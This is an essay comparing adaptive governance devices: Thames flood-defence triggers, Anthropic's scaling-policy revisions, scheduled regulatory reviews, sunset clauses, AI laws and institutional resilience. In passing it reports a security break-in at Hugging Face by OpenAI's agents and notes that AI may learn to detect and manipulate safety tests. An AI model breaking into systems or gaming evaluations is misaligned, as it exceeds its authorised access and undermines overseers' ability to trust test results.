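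The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, and by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. For its new deadlines the agency adopted the highest of the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The agency considers the recent rate comparable to that projection, but to reach 1.15 metres the rise would have to average about 13 mm a year after 2018, more than three times the recent rate. The new deadlines therefore depend on a forecast that the rise will speed up, because the measurements alone could not have justified them.

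The revised plan came out in April 2023, and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose the future barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
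| Have it in operation | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved because new evidence about water levels changed the expected date of failure. The 2021 review had already warned of this, since both the projection and the estimate of present high tides had gone up. The other two changes came from learning how long institutions take to act. The agency still expects to need the new barrier in 2070, but it has to choose one earlier because it now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. The downstream work has the same deadline as before, but its planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

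In 2012 the agency favoured two options, upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. It later reviewed the economics and found that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together. It has therefore kept every option open, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, and will reassess them by 2030.

London's record is good so far. A public body kept measuring for a decade, published what it found, and brought two major deadlines forward by ten years or more without starting a new plan. But changing a date in a document is easy. The expensive decision is still about fourteen years away, and ministers will then have to commit billions of pounds to something that will not operate until 2070. They will also have ten fewer years of evidence about the sea than the original plan would have given them.

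The agency also cannot carry out the whole plan itself. It maintains only 12% of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences (39% by length), and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an Act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected wall and bill the owner, but outside London it has no express power to make owners do the work. The share of defences in the required condition fell from 98.6% to 97.5%, just below the 98% target, in the five years before the review.

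### From plans to works

London is one of the few places to have gone this far. Haasnoot and colleagues collected papers that cited any of three founding works on adaptive pathways, and analysed 238 of them in depth. Case studies appeared in 167, most often about coasts, farming or cities, and mainly in richer countries. Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor, and only 13 also gave values that would trigger action, typically so that a computer model could generate the pathways. Most of this research therefore doesn't specify when to change course.

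Haasnoot and colleagues report that the method made officials more willing to decide under uncertainty, helped them notice choices that would restrict their successors, and led them to consider more options. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, people worried less once they saw that they did not have to do everything at once. These findings come largely from case reports and the researchers' own experience developing and using the method. They are evidence about how people think and plan, but do not show that places with pathways suffer less flooding or spend less than places without them.

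The review found "limited evidence of plan implementation", for three main reasons: ordinary planning law works with fixed maps and rules, officials dislike leaving developers uncertain about what they will be allowed to build, and developers seeking quick returns press politicians who will soon face an election. In the United States, courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties.

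Understanding the uncertainty does not always make people want flexibility, either. In one case in the review, officials who had learned how uncertain the sea level was cited that uncertainty to justify a fixed solution, partly because they doubted that they could enforce a later change. Residents along New Zealand's Hutt River asked for homes to be moved out of the river's way immediately instead of in stages, because the money was available and might not be later. This was reasonable, given that the trigger depended on someone else's future budget. Haasnoot and colleagues also advise against the method where there is little uncertainty or only one workable option.

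New Zealand has tried harder than most countries to use adaptive pathways and has included them in its national coastal guidance. Even Lawrence, one of the method's main advocates and a co-author of the 2024 review, reports in *A Decade of Dynamic Adaptive Decision-making tools in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023) that after ten years there had been many applications, but few had reached implementation because of obstacles in governance and funding. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025), a later review of the same decade, still describes an "implementation gap" in adapting to climate change.

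A well-prepared plan can still stall, as happened on the coast of Hawke's Bay. Three councils began work in late 2014. Two panels of residents, Māori representatives and officials met in eleven workshops and recommended pathways for the most threatened stretches, which a joint committee endorsed in February 2018. The Ministry for the Environment and Hawke's Bay Regional Council (2020), in *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120*, identify three obstacles. The councils could not agree which of them was responsible. The law was badly suited to rules that change when conditions do. And nobody had agreed how to divide the cost between ratepayers in general and the owners whose property the works would protect. An early estimate put that cost at NZ$130–285 million over a century.

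Almost five years after the endorsement, consultants at Traverse Environmental (2022) were still setting out how to develop the triggers, which they noted the pathways needed to be "truly adaptive". In January 2025 the councils delayed the plan over an estimated cost of up to NZ$34 million, as Hamilton-Irvine (2025) reported in *Hawke's Bay*. Hawke's Bay Regional Council now aims to include the strategy in its 2027 long-term plan (*Coastal Hazards*). Further north, Gisborne District Council paused work on its own plan for Wainui Beach in August 2026 (InfrastructureNews, *Wainui coastal adaptation plan put on hold*).

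Agreeing on a trigger does not settle who will pay for the work that follows. In Hawke's Bay, the argument over funding has taken longer than the workshops did. Planners who allow time for design and construction but not for this argument will set their triggers too late.

### Capability thresholds in AI

Some AI developers have similarly promised to add stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

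Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which makes its record easier to follow than most. It revised the policy eight times in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The main changes, taken from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), were these:

| Date | Thresholds | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds one for speeding up AI research. A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided now leads to more tests instead of stricter safeguards | Describes safeguards by the result they should achieve, with fewer specific measures |
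| March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two and adds one for helping state weapons programmes | Drops a promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching the one below |
| May 2025 | No change | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
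| April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold | States that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Minor changes to risk reporting |
| July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again | Lets Anthropic show the complete risk report to fewer staff |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite the most significant update so far. One of Anthropic's two main reasons for it was that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful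 models are available by the time they finish.

The other reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while the rest carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. London doesn't have this problem, because its barrier protects it whether or not other cities build theirs. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The competition argument is serious, but it also applied in 2023, and the promise to pause regardless of rivals gave the original thresholds most of their force.

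The thresholds did lead to action at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for some models, including automated filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it applied the safeguards even where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This response was faster than anything in Hawke's Bay, partly because one company controlled both the decision and the money. The goals that replaced some of the firmer promises have also led to action. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target date.

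Flood triggers are easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's thresholds. A tide gauge records a physical quantity, and the Environment Agency had researchers at Southampton University analyse the records and the Met Office review its findings. Anthropic chooses most of its own tests and decides what the results mean. In February 2026 it said that ruling out the research threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the sea.

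Both bodies can rewrite their own rules. The Environment Agency's process includes consulting its partners and the public before making a change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company's structure. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to consult anyone outside the company. Both bodies also have a financial reason to put off doing what their rules require, since a government saves money by delaying a barrier and a company loses sales by delaying a model.

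An adaptive rule can be expected to change often in a field that moves this fast, and several of Anthropic's revisions added thresholds or outside scrutiny. Which part of the rule changes matters more than how often it changes. On the Thames, the agency keeps the required wall heights fixed and changes only the dates by which it must reach them. When the evidence got worse, it had to reach the same heights sooner. Anthropic has changed the timetable, the definition of the threshold and the response to it. In its first year, it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The reason may be sound, but if every part of a rule can change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being improved or weakened.

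The research threshold, which concerns AI speeding up its own development, has now tested the policy. Anthropic counts it as met if AI can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A doubling means making in one year the progress that would otherwise have taken two. The July 2026 revision added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely making up for a slowdown from other causes. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model probably had not met the threshold. The next day, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

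Those two statements are compatible, and the flood planners recommend deciding on the basis of a forecast when the lead time is long. But Anthropic may have been late. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined the company's private data on models from July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published review, though METR could disclose any removals.

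Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Under the current policy (still version 3.4 as of Anthropic's 2 December update to its policy page), the company will carry out a list of its own measures, such as keeping and analysing records of all critical development work. It must also obtain an outside review if it withholds important parts of its risk report from the public. It promises to delay development in two situations, and it judges for itself whether either applies. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protection is as good as theirs.

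On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently hold back even after giving up an unconditional promise to do so, though it is too early to tell how long the pause will last. The pause covers only general release, so the company can still use new models for its own research, where the danger behind this threshold would arise.

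## Rules written to be revised and powers prepared in advance

A company that sets its own safety thresholds can rewrite any part of them, whereas a legislature can make revision a legal duty that courts enforce. Under planned adaptation, for example, an agency must gather evidence about a rule and revise it on a schedule. Legislatures also use expiry dates, definitions that an agency can update, supervised trials with firms, and powers that go unused until they are needed. All of these make law easier to change, but most also make it harder to predict what the law will be in a few years.

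### Scheduled review

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered federal agencies to review their old rules, but planned adaptation appears to be less common in the United States than those orders would suggest. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 reported initiatives, most of them concerning the environment, health or safety. More than half failed to meet both of their criteria, which were that the review had taken place and that it had changed substantive rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one.

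Other agencies either changed rules without gathering new evidence or gathered evidence without changing any rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which those studies had led it to adjust a rule.

Five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The pressure to adapt generally came from outside the agencies. All five separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, independent of the department that regulates aviation. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities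 have carried out over 80% of them.

McCray and colleagues found understandable reasons for reluctance. A rule that may soon be gone is hard to enforce, an agency that changes its mind looks weak, and officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. McCray and colleagues also suspected that many firms prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. However, a scheduled review gives scientists and their funders a reason to study a question that everyone would otherwise treat as settled. The survey collected examples by asking lawyers and officials, so it probably missed some, but planned adaptation was clearly rare.

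Interest in it has grown since. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered it for driverless cars and synthetic biology. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for all emerging technologies.

### Five-year reviews of air quality

The fullest example is the American system of air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. The agency's scientists summarise what researchers know about a pollutant's health effects, and an independent committee checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a different limit to the head of the agency only after this check.

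The reviews have changed what the agency regulates as well as how strictly. Its standard for airborne particles originally covered visible smoke and dust of all sizes. Studies then linked smaller particles more closely to illness, so the EPA moved to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme to answer the questions that the next reviews would raise. According to figures that McCray and colleagues cite, Clean Air Act rules accounted for about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and particle controls for about 90% of that.

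The EPA has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and started several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to. In the worst delay, the agency left its 1978 lead limit unchanged until 2008, when a review under a court deadline produced one ten times stricter. The schedule therefore served mainly as grounds for a lawsuit, but that still made it more useful than the promised reviews that McCray and colleagues could not trace, which nobody seems to have enforced.

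Frequent reviews do not by themselves keep a rule up to date. If an agency reviews a rule every *T* years and takes *D* years to turn evidence into a new rule, the evidence behind the current rule is *D* years old at the start of each cycle and *T* + *D* at the end. The average is

*T*/2 + *D* years.

If a rule is reviewed every five years and takes two years to rewrite, the average delay between a change in the technology and the revised rule is four and a half years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their controls on AI every three or six months. A six-month cycle would cut the average delay to two and a quarter years, but two of those years would still be spent writing the rule. An agency that wants to keep up with AI therefore has to write rules faster, which usually means less consultation or more delegated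 power.

A review also cannot make officials follow the evidence. In December 2020, under President Trump, the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In February 2024, under President Biden, it cut the limit to 9. In November 2025, with Trump back in office, it asked a court to strike down the cut. These changes in position match the changes of president much more closely than they match the new studies published over those five years.

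### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals contains a more powerful form of scheduled review. Its members must reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. They can then tighten the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree unanimously, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The change, called an adjustment, takes effect six months after formal notice. It binds every member, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

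The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. By 2007 they had adjusted the timetables six times.

Adding a new group of chemicals to the treaty is harder and much slower than speeding up an agreed phase-out, because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

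Evidence clearly drove the adjustments. Between 1987 and 1990 scientists established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell, which made a faster timetable cheaper and weakened the opposition. The same procedure might have achieved much less if the companies had had no substitutes to sell.

Monitoring has also detected violations. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

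Delegated power has limits even under this treaty. In 2006 an American appeals court held that the treaty members' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not enforceable law in the United States. One reason was that treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about letting an international body legislate. The case concerned exemptions, not adjustments, but a new treaty that gave similar powers to an AI body would probably face the same challenge.

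### Expiry dates

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a review harder to avoid, because legislators can't keep the law in force by doing nothing. But the review is meaningful only if somebody evaluates the law before it expires and legislators are willing to let it lapse.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states had followed by the early 1980s. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs because the reviews took a lot of time and rarely led to the abolition of an important agency. Texas has had more success. The permanent staff of its sunset commission study each agency, usually every twelve years, and the legislature has abolished about forty agencies outright.

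Security laws have a poorer record. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. In the United States, sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent and renewed the other two several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the government was using one of the two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When that provision next expired, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

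Few studies compare laws that expire with similar laws that do not, but these individual cases suggest that an expiry date guarantees a vote without guaranteeing an evaluation. The date still gave Snowden's evidence more effect than it might otherwise have had, because Congress could not keep the programme by doing nothing.

Expiry dates can also disrupt long-term investment. The American tax credit for wind power lapsed several times around the turn of the century before Congress renewed it, and in each of 2000, 2002 and 2004 developers installed over 70% less new capacity than in the year before. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to rewrite the law. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to powers that a government might abuse than to rules that people must base long-term plans on.

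### Definitions an agency can update

A law about the most advanced AI models has to define which models it covers, and any number in that definition will go out of date. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold, while an agency with authority over the definition could have changed it much faster.

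Earlier versions of the bill left the definition more open. Winter and Bullock think, however, that legislators added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them. Officials who can update a definition can also stretch it, or narrow it at the request of the firms they regulate. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. They would limit what an agency may change and have elected politicians oversee the agency.

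California's SB 53, a transparency law passed in 2025, takes a cautious approach to planned adaptation by requiring regular review of its definitions but letting only the legislature change them. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

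New York's RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's financial regulator issue regulations, so the office can adjust some details without a new law. New York has already revised the act once. The governor signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act had not yet begun to apply, so this revision came from bargaining rather than experience with the law.

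American courts limit such powers. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's authority to set air quality standards, but in 2022 it ruled that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A legislature that wants an agency to keep an AI law up to date now has to foresee what will need changing, so that it can state precisely what the agency may change.

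### Supervised trials with firms

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of customers while the regulator watches. The two agree beforehand on how long the trial will last, how to protect the customers, and which rules the regulator will relax or interpret. The regulator needs legal power to make exceptions, staff who understand the product, and a way to turn what it learns into general rules.

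Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to a trial. The economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche compared firms that had entered with similar firms that had not, making use of the different times at which firms joined. Entering the sandbox increased a firm's chance of attracting investment by about half, and the amount it raised over the next two years by about 15%. The economists think entry reassured investors both about the firm and about how the regulator would treat it.

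So a sandbox can reduce regulatory uncertainty, at least for the firms inside it. But these figures measure a benefit to firms and do not show whether customers were safer or whether the authority wrote better rules as a result. A sandbox would have to lead to better rules to count as planned adaptation. A regulator that chooses promising firms and publicises their success may also find it awkward to be strict with them later.

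The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027, a year after the original deadline. These sandboxes could show how a hiring tool or a medical device performs under supervision, but a trial with a few hundred users will reveal little about harms that appear only when millions of people use a system.

### Powers held in reserve

A dormant power lets a government act quickly once a stated condition arises, without waiting for a new law. The condition must be clear, staff must know how to use the power, and someone other than the user must be able to deactivate it.

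Requirements to review emergency powers often fail. The American National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency a president has declared. Neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019, and when both voted to do so that year, the president vetoed the resolution. Presidents renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Presidents can also put such powers to new uses. In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency law that no president had used for tariffs before, and the courts had to decide whether the law allowed them.

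Strict safeguards can lead a government to leave a power unused. Britain's general emergency law of 2004 lets ministers make regulations, but these need Parliament's prompt approval and lapse after 30 days. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead relied on older health laws and pushed a new act through Parliament within a week.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, combine several of these devices in a strategy they call radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, and meanwhile build up the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well if they have to. The argument rests on four assumptions:

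1. There is a real possibility that companies will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with both civilian and military uses on this scale will need some government oversight.
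4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth assumption matters most. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Scholars call this the pacing problem, and preparation is an attempt to shorten the delay.

The main proposals, with what the essay says about their cost to firms, are these:

| Proposal | What it would involve | Cost to firms, according to the essay |
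|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers send confidential safety information to a federal agency | About five companies each sending an email every few months |
| Transparency | Developers publish their safety policies | Low, if trade secrets stay out |
| Audits | Outsiders check whether a policy is adequate and whether the company follows it | Somewhat heavier, but still small if the rules are well designed |
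| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report serious dangers even where no law has been broken | A few more baseless lawsuits |
| Testing | Congress gives a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models | Falls on taxpayers |
| Staff | Higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private experts for emergencies | Falls on taxpayers |
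| Flexible rules | Duties that start only when a stated condition arises, and definitions that agencies can update | Less certainty about whom the law covers |

Winter and Bullock also want governments to help protect AI models from theft. As long as Congress has no AI rules of its own, they oppose stopping American states from regulating AI. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, pointing to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

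The essay describes the total burden on AI companies as "negligible". This is plausible for reporting. When the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule, the companies it would have covered did not object to the principle, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details. But the government dropped the rule before it took effect, so the estimate of one email every few months is untested. Audits and flexible definitions will cost more, and nobody has measured how much. Winter and Bullock are more guarded in the institute's announcement of the essay, where they accept that some safety measures hinder innovation and claim only that a useful group of policies does not.

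They are much less cautious about public money, arguing that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of improving such a transition would justify the expense. That reasoning would support nearly any measure that might help, so a government cannot use it to decide which to fund first. Legislators can also push for only a few contested bills at a time, so political effort may be a tighter constraint than money.

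### Replies to both sides

People who want strict rules now, such as a ban on some research or a licence that requires proof of safety, object that preparation leaves the danger in place. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have been bad at predicting technology. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. They add that early rules are hard to undo, and that strict limits in democracies might leave development to authoritarian states. Sweeping bans also have no realistic chance of passing soon, they argue, so even people who want them should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock (2026) adds that anyone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm can reasonably think the strategy too weak, but should still prefer it to the status quo.

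The last point is fair, but the essay's own evidence also helps its critics. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and argue that it therefore should not block state laws, because it would be unlikely to reverse the block. A Congress that passes so few laws may also fail to regulate AI when the time comes, however well informed it is. The strategy needs an agency that already has the authority to act, or a law that takes effect automatically when a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock recommend both in general terms, but they do not say what observation should trigger them. Regulation is to follow once the need "becomes clear", and people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about whether the need is clear.

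Advocates of fewer rules worry that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this worry legitimate and cannot rule it out, but they argue that testing models and hiring experts are not easily abused powers, and that Congress and the White House can restrain an overeager agency. Bullock suggests that companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a competent government will do less damage than a panicked one. This is a good answer to the fear of zealous officials, but a weaker one to abuse by the White House itself, which they describe in the Anthropic case. To guard against that, they suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

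Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that governments license private regulators to supervise AI companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but point out that both proposals depend on a skilled public office to decide who gets a licence. An industry group also cannot compel a company that refuses to join.

### Revising the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, was one of the first large AI laws, and it contains several of the devices above. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. It can also change the computing threshold above which the act presumes a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Winter and Bullock credit the act with this flexibility but note that its core definitions are fixed. For example, the act regulates models rather than companies, so it is often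 unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

The first big revision used ordinary legislation rather than any of these devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and cancelled nothing that already applied. The first of the postponed duties would have begun six days later, so companies that were ready on time had prepared for a deadline that was then postponed.

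The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow the standards are legally presumed to comply with the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

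This is evidence about whether companies and governments were ready, not about whether high-risk AI is more or less dangerous than legislators thought in 2024. There was also political pressure. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) points to the language of simplification and competitiveness around the change. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and criticises the EU for delaying the requirements without fixing that. The arrangement also risks capture, because people from the industry help to write the standards, and delays in writing them postponed the law. Even if nobody stalled on purpose, this weakens the incentive to finish them.

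The revision also made the law stricter in places. It added bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. The bans respond to harms people had already suffered, so they look more like a result of learning than the delays do.

The Commission's November 2025 draft worked more like a trigger. The high-risk duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than a final date. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around. But if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce the duties without them or pass another delay.

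### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on promises from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed commitments with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give oversight staff enough power, accept outside assessment, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

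The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold the first board review. There is no deadline for auditors to finish any of their work.

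An accident did more to prompt the accord than any scheduled review. Duball links the accord to a series of security incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and to developers' own calls to slow down. The incidents were evidence of danger, but the decision to respond with voluntary promises had more to do with politics, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress has not agreed on any.

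The audits could still become a useful source of information, depending on who does them and who sees the results. Each company will choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells such accredited assessments and would gain if they were required. Outsiders also know little about the government's own checks. ARI (2026) published a coalition's letter asking the administration to release its framework for reviewing advanced models, so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

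The new dates give journalists and legislators something to check in January. But if a company misses one, nobody can ask a judge to enforce the accord, whereas campaigners went to court when the EPA left its lead limit unchanged for thirty years.

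## What carries institutions through shocks

A legal duty or power is of little use if the body that holds it stops working in a crisis. Institutional resilience, the capacity to keep performing a function through a shock, depends mainly on reserves, redundancy, diversity, trust and several centres of decision. Governments looking for savings are most likely to cut these in ordinary years, when nobody can see the benefit.

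### What each part does and costs

Reserves are the money, supplies, spare capacity and trained people that an institution does not need on a normal day. In a shock, they give it time to respond. If a hospital has a 60-day supply of masks and use rises fivefold, it has 12 days to find another supplier. In 2006 California began buying mobile hospitals, masks and ventilators for a flu pandemic. In 2011, facing a deficit, it stopped paying the few million dollars a year needed to maintain them, and in 2020 it had to compete for the same kinds of equipment.

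Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job. If a generator has a 10% chance of failing when needed, and generators fail independently, three of them will all fail only 0.1% of the time. But one event may disable them all. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, and there is also a chance *c* of a common cause, the chance of losing everything is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

With *c* at 2%, three generators fail together about 2.1% of the time, and a fourth barely helps. Diversity helps more, because it lowers *c*. After the 2011 tsunami, only one of the thirteen emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant still supplied power. It was air-cooled, while most of the others needed seawater, and it stood on higher ground. Engineers used it to keep two of the six reactors safe. Redundancy means paying for equipment and staff that mostly sit idle in normal times, and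 diversity means training people and stocking parts for several systems, which costs more than doing so for one.

Polycentric governance divides decisions among several partly independent bodies. This can confine a mistake to one place and let one body act when another fails, but how well it does so depends on whether each body may act alone. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 50% chance of responding well in time. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one responds well is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If all five must agree, the chance that all of them respond well is 0.5⁵, or 3%.

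In early 2020 the United States relied on too few centres for coronavirus testing and had too little coordination among the many centres buying medical supplies. In February its Centers for Disease Control sent out a faulty test, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own until the end of the month. A few weeks later the states, left to find their own masks and ventilators, bid against one another for the same stock and drove up the price. Having many centres also means duplicated offices, long negotiations and rules that differ from place to place in ordinary years.

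Trust lets people act on a warning before they can check it, and accept a loss because they expect others to accept one too. Officials then have less enforcement to do at a time when they are already overstretched. They earn trust slowly, by consulting people and admitting mistakes, which can be embarrassing. Trust can also be misplaced, and people who trust an institution may be slow to notice when it goes wrong.

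### Ostrom's design principles

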